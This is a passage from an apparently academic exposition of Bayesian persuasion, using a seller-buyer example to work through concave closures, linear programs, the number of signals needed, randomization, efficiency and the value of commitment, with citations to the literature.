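The prior (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is in the first area, where V is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. State 0 is so likely there that the seller cannot use all of its probability for sales, and each unit of probability on state 1 or state 2 yields 1.5 units of sales. In the second area the buyer always buys, so each extra sale of product 2 replaces a sale of product 1 and adds only 1 to the seller's payoff. In the third area he buys product 2 without any information, so the seller gains nothing by providing it. The coefficients of the linear functions give the value to the seller of a unit of probability on each state.

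No optimal scheme induces the belief (0, 2/3, 1/3), whatever the prior. The buyer takes product 1 at this belief, so the seller gains nothing from the 1/3 probability on state 2, which could support sales of product 2. Splitting the belief evenly between (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1/3, 2/3) raises her expected payoff from 1 to 1.5, the value of the concave closure V at that belief. More generally, if a scheme induces a belief where v̂ is below V, the sender can do better by disclosing more.

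Suppose the prior is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). It lies in the second area, so the seller's best payoff is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.45. She would earn 0 with no disclosure, since p₁ = 0.6 is below 2/3, and 1.2 with full disclosure. A direct check gives the same maximum. She can sell product 2 with probability at most 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, and the total probability of a sale is at most 1, so she earns at most 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.45.

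Two different sets of three outer points reach this payoff:

- (0, 1, 0) with probability 0.55, (0, 1/3, 2/3) with probability 0.15 and (1/3, 0, 2/3) with probability 0.3. The buyer gets 0.55.
- (0, 1, 0) with probability 0.25, (1/3, 2/3, 0) with probability 0.3 and (0, 1/3, 2/3) with probability 0.45. The buyer gets 0.25.

The seller attaches state 0 to product 2 in the first scheme and to product 1 in the second. Under both schemes she sells product 2 with probability 0.45 and product 1 with probability 0.55, so she is indifferent between them, although the buyer is not. The tie arises because an unsuitable product 2 causes him the same loss in state 0 as in state 1. A small change to either loss would break the tie.

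### Checking candidates one by one

A small problem does not even need a linear program. Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, give a procedure that compares finitely many schemes:

1. Find the corners of the region for each action.
2. List the sets of at most |Ω| corners whose convex hull contains the prior.
3. For each set, solve for the weights that average the corners to the prior.
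4. Compute the sender's payoff at each corner, with ties in her favor.
5. Choose the set with the highest expected payoff.

For the prior (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), every set must include (1, 0, 0), because the other six outer points give state 0 a probability of at most 1/3. It must also include one outer point where state 1 is more likely than state 2 and one where state 2 is more likely than state 1. There are three of each, so there are nine candidate sets. The table shows the seller's payoff from each.

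| With (1, 0, 0) and | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1/3, 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| (0, 2/3, 1/3) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Full disclosure ranks in the middle, with 0.6, and the scheme found earlier is best, with 0.9. As Arieli and colleagues explain for problems of this kind, a sender who puts weight on both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) can always gain by moving some of that weight to the belief between them where the receiver is just willing to act.

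Matysková and Montes developed the procedure for a harder problem, in which the receiver can pay for more information after seeing the sender's signal. They show that the sender loses nothing by providing whatever he would have gathered himself. She can therefore restrict herself to beliefs at which he acts without further research. If the cost of research is λ times the expected reduction in entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty), he takes action a at once when

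Σ q(ω) exp([u(b, ω) − u(a, ω)]/λ) ≤ 1 for every rival action b.

These inequalities are linear in q, so the regions are still polytopes, but at beliefs between them the receiver does research. With λ = 1, a buyer who has ruled out state 2 buys product 1 without research only if p₁ is at least 0.91, compared with 2/3 in the standard model. When λ is very large, exp(x/λ) is close to 1 + x/λ, and the condition becomes the usual inequality for C_a. Standard persuasion is therefore the limiting case in which research is never worthwhile. Lowering λ shrinks the regions and can only hurt the sender. It can also hurt the receiver, because the sender may respond by disclosing less.

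Listing candidates becomes impractical as problems grow. A seller with ten products and a threshold above 1/2 has eleven states and 111 outer points, which give more than 470 trillion sets of eleven outer points. The outer-point program has only 111 variables and eleven equations, and a computer can solve it without listing the sets.

### Three ways to state the problem

The obedience program, the outer-point program and the concave closure all give the same best payoff, but they differ in what one must compute first and what one learns from the answer. Vohra, Toikka and Vohra similarly distinguish among splitting the prior, concavification and obedience, and note that concavification does not explicitly identify the optimal scheme.

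| | Obedience program | Outer-point program | Concave closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | a joint mass for each state and action | a weight for each outer point | a function on the whole simplex |
| General size | \|Ω\|\|A\| variables, \|Ω\| equations, \|A\|(\|A\| − 1) obedience constraints | one variable per outer point, \|Ω\| equations | finitely many linear pieces |
| Buyer example | 9 variables, 3 equations, 6 obedience constraints | 7 variables, 3 equations | 3 pieces |
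| Needed beforehand | both players' payoffs | all outer points and v̂ at each | v̂, or its values at the outer points |
| Best use | computing one optimal scheme | many priors or senders facing one receiver | seeing how the payoff varies with the prior |

The outer-point program is slightly smaller in the buyer example, but it can be much larger in other problems. Suppose a suitable product gains the buyer 19 and an unsuitable one costs him 1, so his threshold is 1/20. With 20 products, he buys nothing when each has at most a 1/20 probability of suiting him. These beliefs form a 20-dimensional cube with 2²⁰ corners, which is more than a million. The obedience program for the same problem has 21 × 21 = 441 variables.

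If the states and actions are numbers and the receiver wants to minimize the squared distance between his action and the state, the obedience program only has to include constraints between neighboring actions. The number of constraints then grows with |A| + |Ω| instead of |A|². Vohra, Toikka and Vohra give a worst-case bound on the computation, proportional to |A||Ω|(|A| + |Ω|)^1.5 times the length of the input.

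The corners are also useful when the sender does not know the regions exactly. In the learning problem of Bacchiocchi and colleagues, she estimates the regions from the receiver's responses, then solves a linear program over the corners of the estimated regions. For a problem of fixed size, the program's value falls short of the true optimum by at most an amount proportional to the estimation error.

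## How many signals are needed, and which beliefs does an optimal scheme induce?

A sender never needs more than min(|A|, |Ω|) signals, the smaller of the number of actions and the number of states. The seller's problem has three states and three actions, and the best scheme at the prior (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) uses three signals.

### Two limits on the number of signals

The limit |A| follows from the recommendation principle, since merging all the signals that lead to the same action leaves one signal per action.

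The limit of |Ω| signals comes from the geometry of the concave closure. A point on the graph of v̂ has |Ω| − 1 coordinates for the belief and one for the height, so the graph lies in a space of |Ω| dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, any convex combination of points in d dimensions is a convex combination of at most d + 1 of them, which gives a limit of |Ω| + 1 signals. The limit drops to |Ω| because the best payoff V(μ₀) lies on the upper boundary of the convex hull of the graph, so some plane passes through the point at height V(μ₀) above the prior and has the whole graph on or below it. The points that the best scheme averages must all lie on this plane, because their average does and none of them is above it. The plane has |Ω| − 1 dimensions, so applying the theorem within it gives at most |Ω| points. Kamenica and Gentzkow get the same limit from a version of the theorem for connected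 sets.

For example, the judge can acquit, fine (if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5) or imprison (if it is at least 0.8), but two signals are enough because there are only two states. If the prior is 0.3, the prosecutor moves the judge's belief to 0 or 0.5, so he never imprisons the defendant. If the prior is 0.6, she moves his belief to 0.5 or 0.8, so he never acquits. Kamenica adds that |Ω| signals also suffice for several receivers if they all see the same signal.

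### Removing a signal by shifting weights

At the prior (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the seller has two equally good schemes that induce three outer points each. If she tosses a fair coin to choose between them, she induces four beliefs:

- (0, 1, 0) with probability 0.4
- (1/3, 2/3, 0) with probability 0.15
- (0, 1/3, 2/3) with probability 0.3
- (1/3, 0, 2/3) with probability 0.15

These beliefs are the corners of a parallelogram. She can therefore take probability t from each of (0, 1, 0) and (1/3, 0, 2/3), and add t to each of the other two, without changing the average belief. Her payoff also stays the same, because she loses t sales of each product and gains t back. At t = 0.15 the belief (1/3, 0, 2/3) drops out, which leaves one of the original schemes. Shifting 0.15 in the opposite direction removes (1/3, 2/3, 0) and leaves the other.

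Aybas and Turkel (2026), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, use this kind of shift to prove that some optimal scheme always has affinely independent posteriors. If the posteriors μᵢ of an optimal scheme are not affinely independent, there are numbers λᵢ, not all zero, with Σ λᵢ = 0 and Σ λᵢ μᵢ = 0. Changing each weight from τ(μᵢ) to τ(μᵢ) + tλᵢ keeps the scheme Bayes plausible and changes the sender's payoff by t Σ λᵢ v̂(μᵢ). This sum must be zero, because otherwise a small shift in one direction would improve an optimal scheme. The sender can therefore increase t until some weight reaches zero, drop that belief, and repeat until the remaining posteriors are affinely independent. The belief simplex contains at most |Ω| affinely independent points, so the argument also proves that some optimal scheme uses at most |Ω| signals.

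### Fewer signals or corner beliefs

Some optimal scheme always induces only outer points, and some optimal scheme always uses at most |A| signals, but there may be no optimal scheme that does both. In one of the seller's two original schemes at the prior (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the buyer buys product 2 at both (1/3, 0, 2/3) and (0, 1/3, 2/3), and product 1 at (0, 1, 0), so the seller needs only two signals. Merging the two signals for product 2, which have probabilities 0.3 and 0.15, gives the belief (2/9, 1/9, 2/3) with probability 0.45. This belief is not an outer point, because it lies in the interior of an edge of the region for product 2.

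No two outer points would do as well. To earn 1.45, the seller must sell product 2 with probability 0.45, which requires p₂ = 2/3 whenever the buyer buys it and p₂ = 0 whenever he buys product 1. Four pairs of outer points meet these conditions, but they give state 0 an average probability of 0, 0.15, about 0.18 or 1/3, none of which equals its prior probability of 0.1.

### When the receiver takes the sender's worst action

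In the courtroom example, the judge acquits only when he is certain of innocence. Kamenica and Gentzkow generalize this result. They call an action the worst if the sender gets strictly less from it than from any other action in every state. If an optimal scheme leads the receiver to take the worst action, that action must be his only best choice in every state he still considers possible.

Suppose instead that the receiver takes the sender's worst action while giving positive probability to a state in which another action is at least as good for him. The sender can split his belief into certainty of that state and the belief that remains after ruling it out. When he is certain of that state, he takes an action she strictly prefers, since he breaks ties in her favor. At the remaining belief, his action is at least as good for her as before, so she gains overall.

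Buying nothing is the seller's worst action. Under her best scheme for the prior (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the buyer buys nothing only at (1, 0, 0), where he knows that neither product suits him. Under her simple split into (0, 0, 1) and (0.75, 0.25, 0), he buys nothing at the second belief, even though product 1 may suit him. Disclosing state 1 as well raises her payoff from 0.4 to 0.6.

The action has to be the sender's worst in every state. If the seller lost 1 on each sale of product 1, she would rather sell nothing than sell product 1. Her best scheme would always send the signal for product 2 in state 2, send it with probability 1/6 in state 0, and send a single other signal otherwise. After the other signal, the buyer's belief would be (5/7, 2/7, 0), and he would buy nothing even though product 1 suits him with probability 2/7.

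### When is the receiver indifferent?

The judge is indifferent whenever he convicts. With more than two actions, the receiver's indifference holds only under some conditions. A belief is interior if it gives every state positive probability. An action is best attainable if, at every belief where the receiver does something else, the sender would strictly prefer that he took this action. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that if the sender gains from persuasion and there are finitely many actions, an optimal scheme leaves the receiver indifferent between two actions at every induced belief that is interior or leads to a best-attainable action.

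They need a regularity assumption, which excludes any action a with both of these properties:

- At every belief, the sender likes a at least as much as the action the receiver takes.
- At some belief where the receiver takes a different action, she likes the two equally.

Any such coincidence disappears after a slight change in her payoffs.

Suppose an optimal scheme induces an interior belief μ at which the receiver strictly prefers a. If at some other belief the sender preferred the receiver's choice to a, she could gain by splitting μ, just as she gains by splitting a prior. Because the scheme is optimal, no such gain is possible, so at every belief she likes a at least as much as his choice. By the regularity assumption, she strictly prefers a wherever he chooses something else.

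Because the sender gains from persuasion, the scheme must also induce a belief μ′ at which the receiver takes another action. Since he strictly prefers a at μ, he still takes it if his belief moves slightly toward μ′. The sender can therefore send the signal for μ in a few of the cases that previously produced μ′. He then takes a in those cases too, and she gains, so the scheme was not optimal. If a is a best-attainable action, the second step is enough, and μ need not be interior.

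The buyer example satisfies the regularity assumption. Product 2 is the only action the seller likes at least as much as the buyer's choice at every belief, and she strictly prefers it wherever he chooses something else. Product 2 is therefore best attainable, and the buyer must be indifferent whenever he buys it. He is indifferent at (1/3, 0, 2/3) and also at the interior belief (2/9, 1/9, 2/3). The result does not cover product 1 at beliefs on an edge of the triangle. At the prior (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), with probability 0.55, one optimal scheme tells him that product 1 is certain to suit him, and he then strictly prefers to buy it.

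The assumption also matters. If the seller earned 2 on either product, then at the same prior she could assign masses of (0.05, 0.55, 0.05) to product 1 and (0.05, 0.05, 0.25) to product 2. The buyer's belief in the recommended product would be about 0.85 for product 1 and 0.71 for product 2. Both posteriors are interior, and he strictly prefers to buy at both posteriors. The scheme is optimal because he always buys.

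Kamenica and Gentzkow use the two results to describe the best product trial that a firm with one product can offer. Consumers who do not buy are sure that the product is not for them, and those who buy are just willing to, so the firm captures all the gains from trade. With a second product, the firm may not capture all of them. The buyer who learns that product 1 suits him keeps the whole gain of 1, because the seller could mix state 0 into that signal only by losing sales of product 2.

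### A sender with too few signals

Some senders can use only a limited number of signals. A bank's loan officer, for example, has to fit each assessment into the bank's rating grades. Aybas and Turkel cite a 1998 survey of the fifty largest American banks, where the number of grades ranged from two to the low twenties. They study a sender who can use at most k signals. Her best payoff V_k(μ₀) is the highest average of v̂ over at most k beliefs that average to the prior. They call V_k the k-concavification of v̂. V_k(μ₀) equals v̂(μ₀) when k = 1 and V(μ₀) once k reaches min(|A|, |Ω|).

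At the prior (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), a seller with two signals cannot make a sale after both, because the buyer buys only when state 0 has probability at most 1/3. She can sell only one product, with probability at most 0.3, so she chooses product 2 and earns 0.6. With a third signal she can earn 0.9. One optimal scheme with two signals induces the posteriors (1/3, 0, 2/3) and (5/7, 2/7, 0), and she would use the same scheme if selling product 1 lost her money.

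Under this scheme the buyer takes the sender's worst action without being certain, and one of his beliefs is not an outer point. The result about worst actions and the outer-point theorem both rely on splitting a belief, which can require an extra signal. The affine independence result still holds, because its proof shifts weights between beliefs, which can only remove signals.

V_k need not be concave. With two signals, the seller earns 0.6 at the prior (0.6, 0.4, 0) and 1.2 at (0.6, 0, 0.4), but only 0.6 at the prior halfway between them. To find V_k, Aybas and Turkel take the ordinary concave closure on each flat (k − 1)-dimensional slice of the simplex through the prior. With two signals and three states, the slices are line segments, so the sender solves a two-state problem on each and picks the segment with the highest value.

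In problems like the buyer example, with a threshold Tᵢ above 1/2 for each product, the seller can sell product i with probability at most pᵢ/Tᵢ. If she has k signals and the k largest of these limits add up to less than 1, one signal must lead to no purchase. She uses the others for the k − 1 products with the highest vᵢpᵢ/Tᵢ, where vᵢ is her earnings per sale. This value is 0.3 for product 1 and 0.6 for product 2, so she earns 0.6 with two signals and 0.9 with three, as before.

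If the limits add up to 1 or more, this ranking can pick the wrong products. Suppose she has two signals and three products, with limits of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 and earnings of 1, 1 and 3 per sale. The ranking picks the first two products, from which she earns 1 in total. She would earn 1.4 by selling the third with probability 0.2 and the first with probability 0.8.

### What is one more signal worth?

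Aybas and Turkel also bound the value of an extra signal in any persuasion problem. If we set the sender's lowest possible payoff to 0 and she already has k ≥ 2 signals, then

V_{k+1} − V_k ≤ (2/(k − 1)) V_k.

To prove this, we arrange the k + 1 beliefs of her best scheme in a circle and merge one pair of neighbors. This can be done in k + 1 ways, each giving a scheme with k signals. Each belief is merged in two of these schemes and keeps its contribution to her payoff in the other k − 1. Merged beliefs contribute at least 0. The k + 1 schemes therefore earn at least (k − 1)/(k + 1) of V_{k+1} on average, so the best of them earns at least that much. Rearranging gives the bound.

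In the buyer example, merging "nothing" with "product 1" leaves a value of 0.6, merging "nothing" with "product 2" leaves 0.3, and merging the two products leaves 0. The average is 0.3, a third of 0.9, as the argument requires. The upper bound on the gain from the third signal is 1.2, and the actual gain is 0.3.

Other problems reach the bound. Suppose a seller earns 1 on each of three products, each product suits the buyer with probability 2/9, and none does with probability 1/3. His threshold is still 2/3. With three signals, she can mix 1/9 of the "none" state into each recommendation and always make a sale, which earns 1. With two signals, she cannot always make a sale, because any two products suit him with a total probability of only 4/9. So she uses one signal to sell one product, with probability 1/3. The third signal adds 2/3, twice what she had, while the second added 1/3. The percentage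 gain that the bound allows falls as k grows, but the absolute gain can rise.

### When the receiver prefers fewer signals

An earlier version of *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2024) shows that limiting the number of signals the sender can use can help the receiver. In its example, an advertiser faces customers who are a mismatch for its product with probability 0.65, a weak match with probability 0.1 and a strong match with probability 0.25. A customer can hide the ad, ignore it, click or purchase. Hiding gives the customer 0. A click gives −150 for a mismatch, 200 for a weak match and 100 for a strong match, and a purchase gives −150, 100 and 200. The customer hides the ad if a mismatch has probability at least 2/3, clicks if a weak match does, purchases if a strong match does, and otherwise ignores the ad. The advertiser earns 1 from a click or a purchase and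 0 otherwise.

| Scheme | Posteriors, with probabilities | Advertiser | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ads | (1, 0, 0): 0.475; (1/3, 2/3, 0): 0.15; (1/3, 0, 2/3): 0.375 | 0.525 | 43.75 |
| Two ads, weak matches mixed with strong ones | (1, 0, 0): 0.625; (1/15, 4/15, 2/3): 0.375 | 0.375 | 56.25 |
| Two ads, mismatches mixed with strong matches | (0.84, 0.16, 0): 0.625; (1/3, 0, 2/3): 0.375 | 0.375 | 31.25 |

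With three ads, the advertiser mixes mismatched customers into both of the ads that work, and mismatched customers click or purchase with total probability 0.175. With two ads, it can mix the weak matches into the ad for strong ones instead, which lowers this probability to 0.025. The customer gains 12.5 on average.

This gain depends on a tie: the advertiser earns just as much with the other two-ad scheme, which leaves the customer worse off than three ads do. A small change in the customer's payoffs could break the tie either way, so a limit on the number of ads could help or hurt customers.

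## When must the sender randomize, and what depends on it?

In state 0, where neither product suits the buyer, the seller recommends buying nothing with probability 2/3 and each product with probability 1/6. If she had to give the same recommendation every time in a given state, she could earn only 0.6, because state 0 is three times as likely as each of the other two states and the buyer would refuse any product she recommended whenever the state was 0. Randomizing raises her payoff by 0.3. But it can also lead to an outcome that wastes payoffs, and it requires her to follow a rule she would rather break once she knows the state.

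### Counting the recommendations

At a corner of the polytope of obedient schemes, the number of positive joint masses is at most the number of states plus the number of binding obedience constraints. If there were more, the row equations and binding constraints would be too few to determine the positive masses, so the sender could change them slightly in either of two opposite directions and still satisfy every constraint. The scheme would then lie midway between two other obedient schemes and could not be a corner.

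Every state needs at least one recommendation, so a corner solution has at most one extra recommendation for each binding constraint. If no constraint binds, it never randomizes. The prosecutor has two states and one binding constraint, and her scheme has three positive masses, one on outcome g for the guilty and one on each outcome for the innocent. The seller has three states and two binding constraints, and she uses all five masses that this allows, three of them in state 0.

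### Random recommendations and waste

An outcome lists the probability of each action in each state. Arieli and colleagues count the actions that an outcome uses in each state and add up the counts. They prove that generically, meaning for all payoffs except a set of zero volume, an outcome is Pareto efficient only if this total is less than the number of players plus the number of states. With two players, an efficient outcome can therefore randomize in at most one state, and only between two actions. The seller's total is 5, which fails the condition because it is not less than 2 + 3.

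The proof uses the fact that every efficient outcome maximizes some weighted sum of the players' payoffs, with positive weights. The weights are the same in every state, and any action used in a state must maximize the weighted sum there, because otherwise switching to a better action would raise the total. Two actions used in the same state must therefore give equal weighted sums, which is a linear equation in the weights. With two players, only the ratio of the weights matters. One such equation fixes the ratio, and a second contradicts it unless the payoffs happen to give the same ratio.

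The buyer example has many coincidences in its payoffs, so we should check it directly. Give the seller's payoff weight 1 and the buyer's weight λ. In state 0, the weighted sum is 0 for buying nothing, 1 − 2λ for product 1, and 2 − 2λ for product 2. The first two are equal only if λ = 1/2, and the first and third only if λ = 1. No weights make all three sums equal, so the outcome is inefficient.

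Replacing product 1 with product 2 in state 0 improves on this outcome. The buyer loses 2 on either product in that state, so his expected payoff stays at 0. The seller earns an extra 1 with probability 0.1, so her expected payoff rises from 0.9 to 1.0. The resulting outcome is efficient because it maximizes the sum of the two payoffs in every state.

However, the buyer would not follow the recommendation of product 2. It would now combine mass 0.2 from state 0 with mass 0.2 from state 2, so his belief that the product suits him would be only 1/2. Following it would contribute −0.2 to his expected payoff, and following the recommendation of product 1 would contribute 0.2, so he would lose nothing by promising in advance to follow both. But he would have no reason to keep the promise after hearing "product 2".

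A scheme with a low count can still be inefficient. Suppose the seller discloses states 1 and 2 truthfully and recommends product 1 with probability 1/6 in state 0. The count is 4 and she earns 0.7. If she recommended product 2 instead in those state 0 cases, she would earn 0.8 and the buyer would be no worse off.

Arieli and colleagues apply their theorem to problems like the buyer example, with one safe action and several risky ones, where no two risky actions are ever best at the same belief. There, the outcome of persuasion is generically inefficient for a set of priors with positive volume. If the receiver uses the same threshold for every risky action, the outcome is also generically inefficient whenever that threshold exceeds a certain level below 1, which depends on the prior.

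Above that level, the sender's best scheme recommends the safe action and every risky one. As in the seller's best scheme, the receiver is never certain that a risky action suits him, so each of the n risky actions is used in at least two states. The safe action is used in state 0, which makes at least 2n + 1 state-action pairs in total. Efficiency requires fewer than n + 3, so the scheme is inefficient when n is 2 or more.

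The level is the larger of 1 − p₀ and 1 − q, where q is the probability of the least likely risky state, given that the state is not 0. For the prior (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the level is 0.5, which is below the buyer's threshold of 2/3. For the prior (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), it is 0.9, which is above the threshold, so the result does not apply. With this second prior, the seller has an efficient optimal scheme, the one that gives the buyer 0.55. A weight of 1/3 on the buyer's payoff supports this scheme in every state.

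### Why two actions are different

With two actions, this conflict between obedience and efficiency disappears. *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion* (Ichihashi, 2019) proves that the receiver obeys a direct scheme with two recommendations if and only if following it gives him at least the expected payoff he would get with no information.

In the judge's case, one inequality replaces both obedience constraints: his overall payoff from following the scheme must be at least his payoff without information. Without information he acquits. If he preferred to acquit after hearing "convict", following the scheme would be worse for him than always acquitting. So if the inequality holds, he is willing to convict when told to. His beliefs average to the prior, where he prefers to acquit, so he is also willing to acquit when told to.

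The scheme therefore stays obedient after any change that leaves the judge no worse off. The prosecutor would already have made any such change that benefited her, so her best scheme is efficient, except possibly when several schemes tie for best. With three actions, the buyer's overall payoff can stay the same while one recommendation becomes bad for him and another becomes good.

An efficient outcome can still leave the receiver badly off. Ichihashi asks whether a regulator could help the receiver by limiting what the sender can find out. If the sender prefers the same action in every state, as the prosecutor does, no such limit changes the receiver's payoff. In an example where the sender and receiver agree in two of three equally likely states, a suitable limit raises the receiver's payoff from 0 to 1/3 and lowers the sender's from 2/3 to 1/3.

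### The temptation to break the rule

Suppose the seller learns the state and can then say anything. In state 0, her rule is usually to recommend nothing, but she could make a sale by saying "product 2" to a trusting buyer. Even if the buyer later learned that the state was 0, this would not prove she had cheated, because under her rule she sometimes makes each of the three recommendations in that state. Only the frequencies of her recommendations over many sales could reveal cheating.

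Without commitment, the buyer cannot trust the seller's recommendations. In a cheap-talk equilibrium, every message the seller uses must earn her the same amount, or she would send only the better ones. The buyer's beliefs average to the prior, so after at least one message he gives state 0 probability at least 0.6 and buys nothing. The seller therefore earns 0 after every message.

The result changes if the seller can prove the state but can't commit to a rule. She would offer proof in states 1 and 2, and the buyer would take a lack of proof as a sign of state 0. The table compares the cases for a seller who knows the state.

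| What the seller can do | What the buyer learns | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say anything, without commitment | nothing that would make him buy | 0 | 0 |
| Prove the state or stay silent, without commitment | the state | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Commit to a rule without randomization | the state | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Commit to any rule | part of the truth | 0.9 | 0 |

Commitment makes this buyer better informed if messages are unverifiable and less informed if they are verifiable. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) derives both effects in a framework that includes cheap talk, disclosure of evidence and Bayesian persuasion.

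### When does commitment have value?

Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, compare the sender's best payoff under commitment with her best cheap-talk equilibrium payoff. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions, commitment generically has value if and only if a committed sender gains from randomizing.

For one direction, suppose some optimal scheme does not randomize. Generically, the receiver then strictly prefers his action after each message, so small changes in the scheme would not change his response. If in some state the sender preferred an action that the scheme produces only in other states, she could gain by occasionally sending the message for that action in that state. This would contradict optimality, so in every state she already gets her favorite of the actions the scheme produces and has no reason to deviate from it.

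For the other direction, suppose cheap talk gives the sender her commitment payoff. Generically, the receiver does not randomize in such an equilibrium, because that would require both players to be indifferent between the same two actions at the same belief. The sender is also generically not indifferent between two actions in any state, so all the messages she sends in a given state lead to the same action. She can therefore replace them with a single message and stop randomizing.

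This proof does not cover a sender whose payoffs are the same in every state, because that equality is itself a coincidence. Kamenica and Lin prove the result separately for such senders and show that, generically, commitment has no value to them only if disclosing nothing is already optimal. In the buyer example, disclosing nothing is optimal when the prior has p₂ ≥ 2/3, because the buyer then buys product 2 anyway.

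The theorem links the gains from commitment and randomization but not their sizes. At the prior (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the seller gains 0.9 from commitment and 0.3 from randomization. Kamenica and Lin construct problems in which either gain is arbitrarily large while the other is arbitrarily small.

They also show that commitment generically has value if the sender needs to randomize in her best cheap-talk equilibrium. The prior (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) is an example. The seller can say "product 2" in states 0 and 2 and occasionally in state 1, so that a buyer who hears it believes with probability exactly 2/3 that product 2 suits him, and say "product 1" otherwise. If he buys product 2 only half the time when she recommends it, both messages earn her 1, and she has no reason to lie. Without randomizing she would earn 0 in any cheap-talk equilibrium, and with commitment she earns 1.45. Cheap talk is also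 inefficient here, because the buyer sometimes turns down product 2 when it suits him. Suppose the sender's payoffs differ across actions but do not depend on the state, and every action is best for the receiver at some belief. Arieli and colleagues prove that cheap talk is then efficient only if it always leads to the sender's favorite action.

Kamenica and Lin measure how common it is for commitment to have no value by drawing all payoffs at random. With |A| actions, the share of such problems is at least 1/|A|^|A|, and it approaches this number as the number of states grows. The bound is 1/4 for two actions and 1/27 for three. When there are many states, these are mostly problems in which the sender can name her favorite action in each state and the receiver is willing to take it. For each of the |A| actions, the chance that he is willing is 1/|A|. Real preferences are not random draws,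 so these shares don't measure how often commitment matters in practice.

A sender can randomize without tossing coins, as when the school in Kamenica and Lin's main application bases grades partly on traits that neither it nor employers care about. Kamenica and Lin call such a policy unfair, because students who are alike in every relevant way get different grades. Their theorem implies that a school generically values commitment to a grading policy if and only if its ideal policy is unfair. They conclude that a school that imposes a grading curve or a cap on average grades would ideally grade unfairly. This inference assumes that the school and its teachers want the same thing. Kamenica and Lin acknowledge that a school may also cap grades to stop teachers from giving everyone high marks to avoid complaints.

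The equivalence depends on there being finitely many states. If there is a continuum of states, none with positive probability, and finitely many actions, the sender never needs to randomize because she can divide the states as finely as she likes, but commitment can still have value.

### How strong is the assumption?

Besides giving legal and institutional examples, Kamenica and Gentzkow defend commitment by showing that, under an optimal scheme, the sender would never want to generate further information for the receiver. This answers the worry that a sender who plans to gather only partial information might want to keep investigating after an unhelpful result.

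They also let the sender see the result privately and conceal some or all of it. As long as the receiver knows which scheme the sender chose and the sender's messages are verifiable, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the standard model. For example, if the prosecutor hides an outcome i, the judge can infer what she is hiding and acquit.

The assumption is easiest to accept when the receiver watches the test himself, as in a public taste test or a limited trial version of software. The randomness is then part of the test, so nobody has to keep a promise to randomize. The assumption is harder to accept for a hospital-rating agency that already has all the facts, because the agency must follow its disclosure rule even when it would prefer to give another rating.

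Disclosure laws alone do not justify the assumption that the sender can commit. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if an unexpected witness comes forward, the *Brady* ruling may force a prosecutor to reveal evidence that she would never have chosen to generate. Their model therefore also requires the prosecutor to control what information exists. Where commitment is doubtful, they offer their result as an upper bound on the sender's gain, since no other form of communication gives her a larger one.

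### Reaching the same payoff without commitment

Arieli and Stewart show that a sender can sometimes reach this upper bound without commitment. Their sender designs experiments in private, sees the outcomes, and can disclose any subset of them but can't fabricate results. The receiver doesn't know how many experiments she could run, so he can't tell whether she is hiding some.

The sender can still earn the full persuasion payoff in equilibrium if she can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has a punishing action. A punishing action is an action, or a random choice among actions, that is best for him at some belief and that the sender never prefers, in any state, to an action her optimal scheme recommends. He takes it whenever she discloses something unexpected. Such an action always exists if her payoffs do not depend on the state.

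Suppose the seller can run exactly two tests. She designs a test that always indicates the right product in states 1 and 2. In state 0 it gives "nothing" with probability √(2/3), or about 0.816, "product 1" with probability 0.096 and "product 2" with probability 0.087. She runs it twice and discloses only the result she likes best. In state 0 both results are "nothing" with probability 2/3, and she discloses "product 1" and "product 2" with probability 1/6 each, as in her optimal scheme.

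If the buyer ignored the seller's selection, a single "product 2" result would lead him to believe with probability 0.79 that the product suits him. But he knows that the seller picked the better of two results, so his belief is only 2/3, which is just enough for him to buy. The seller uses a more accurate test to make up for her selective disclosure.

In this equilibrium the buyer may respond implausibly to unexpected evidence. He could refuse to buy product 2 even if the seller unexpectedly proved that it suits him. Arieli and Stewart therefore also study a stricter equilibrium, in which he can't believe in a state that the evidence rules out. The sender still reaches the persuasion payoff if, for every set of states that the evidence might leave open, the receiver has a suitable punishment based on a belief that puts weight only on those states. The buyer example meets this condition because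 proof of state 1 or state 2 earns the seller only the sale she would have made anyway, and if the evidence leaves more than one state open, the buyer can hold a belief at which he buys nothing.

The result can fail without a punishing action. In one example, the sender prefers that the receiver act in the bad state and stay passive in the good one, but her optimal scheme always makes him act in the good state. If she can sometimes run a second experiment, she can use it to learn the state and stay silent when the state is good. No response by the receiver punishes her in both states, and she cannot reach the persuasion payoff in equilibrium.

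The sender may not earn the full persuasion payoff if she can't always run an experiment. Suppose that with some probability she can't run any, and that her payoffs do not depend on the state. Arieli and Stewart prove that she can still earn the persuasion payoff if and only if this probability is at most a limit. The limit is the lowest probability, across the states, with which her optimal scheme recommends its worst action for her. The seller never recommends "nothing" in state 1 or state 2, and the prosecutor never recommends acquitting the guilty, so the limit is zero in both examples. Even a small chance of having no test then prevents them from earning the full payoff.

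The seller also depends on the ban on fabrication. If she could misreport her results, her messages would be cheap talk and she would earn 0. Reputation might then help her, since Arieli and Stewart cite models in which concern for reputation lets a cheap-talk sender reach the persuasion payoff, at least approximately and under some conditions.

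## What do the prices in the dual program show?

We counted the sales that each state can support and so proved that the seller cannot earn more than 0.9 at the prior (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). A second linear program, called the dual, gives a proof of this kind for every persuasion problem with finitely many states and actions. Its solution also gives each state a price, which is how much the sender's best payoff rises per unit of extra probability on that state.

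### A ceiling on the sender's payoff

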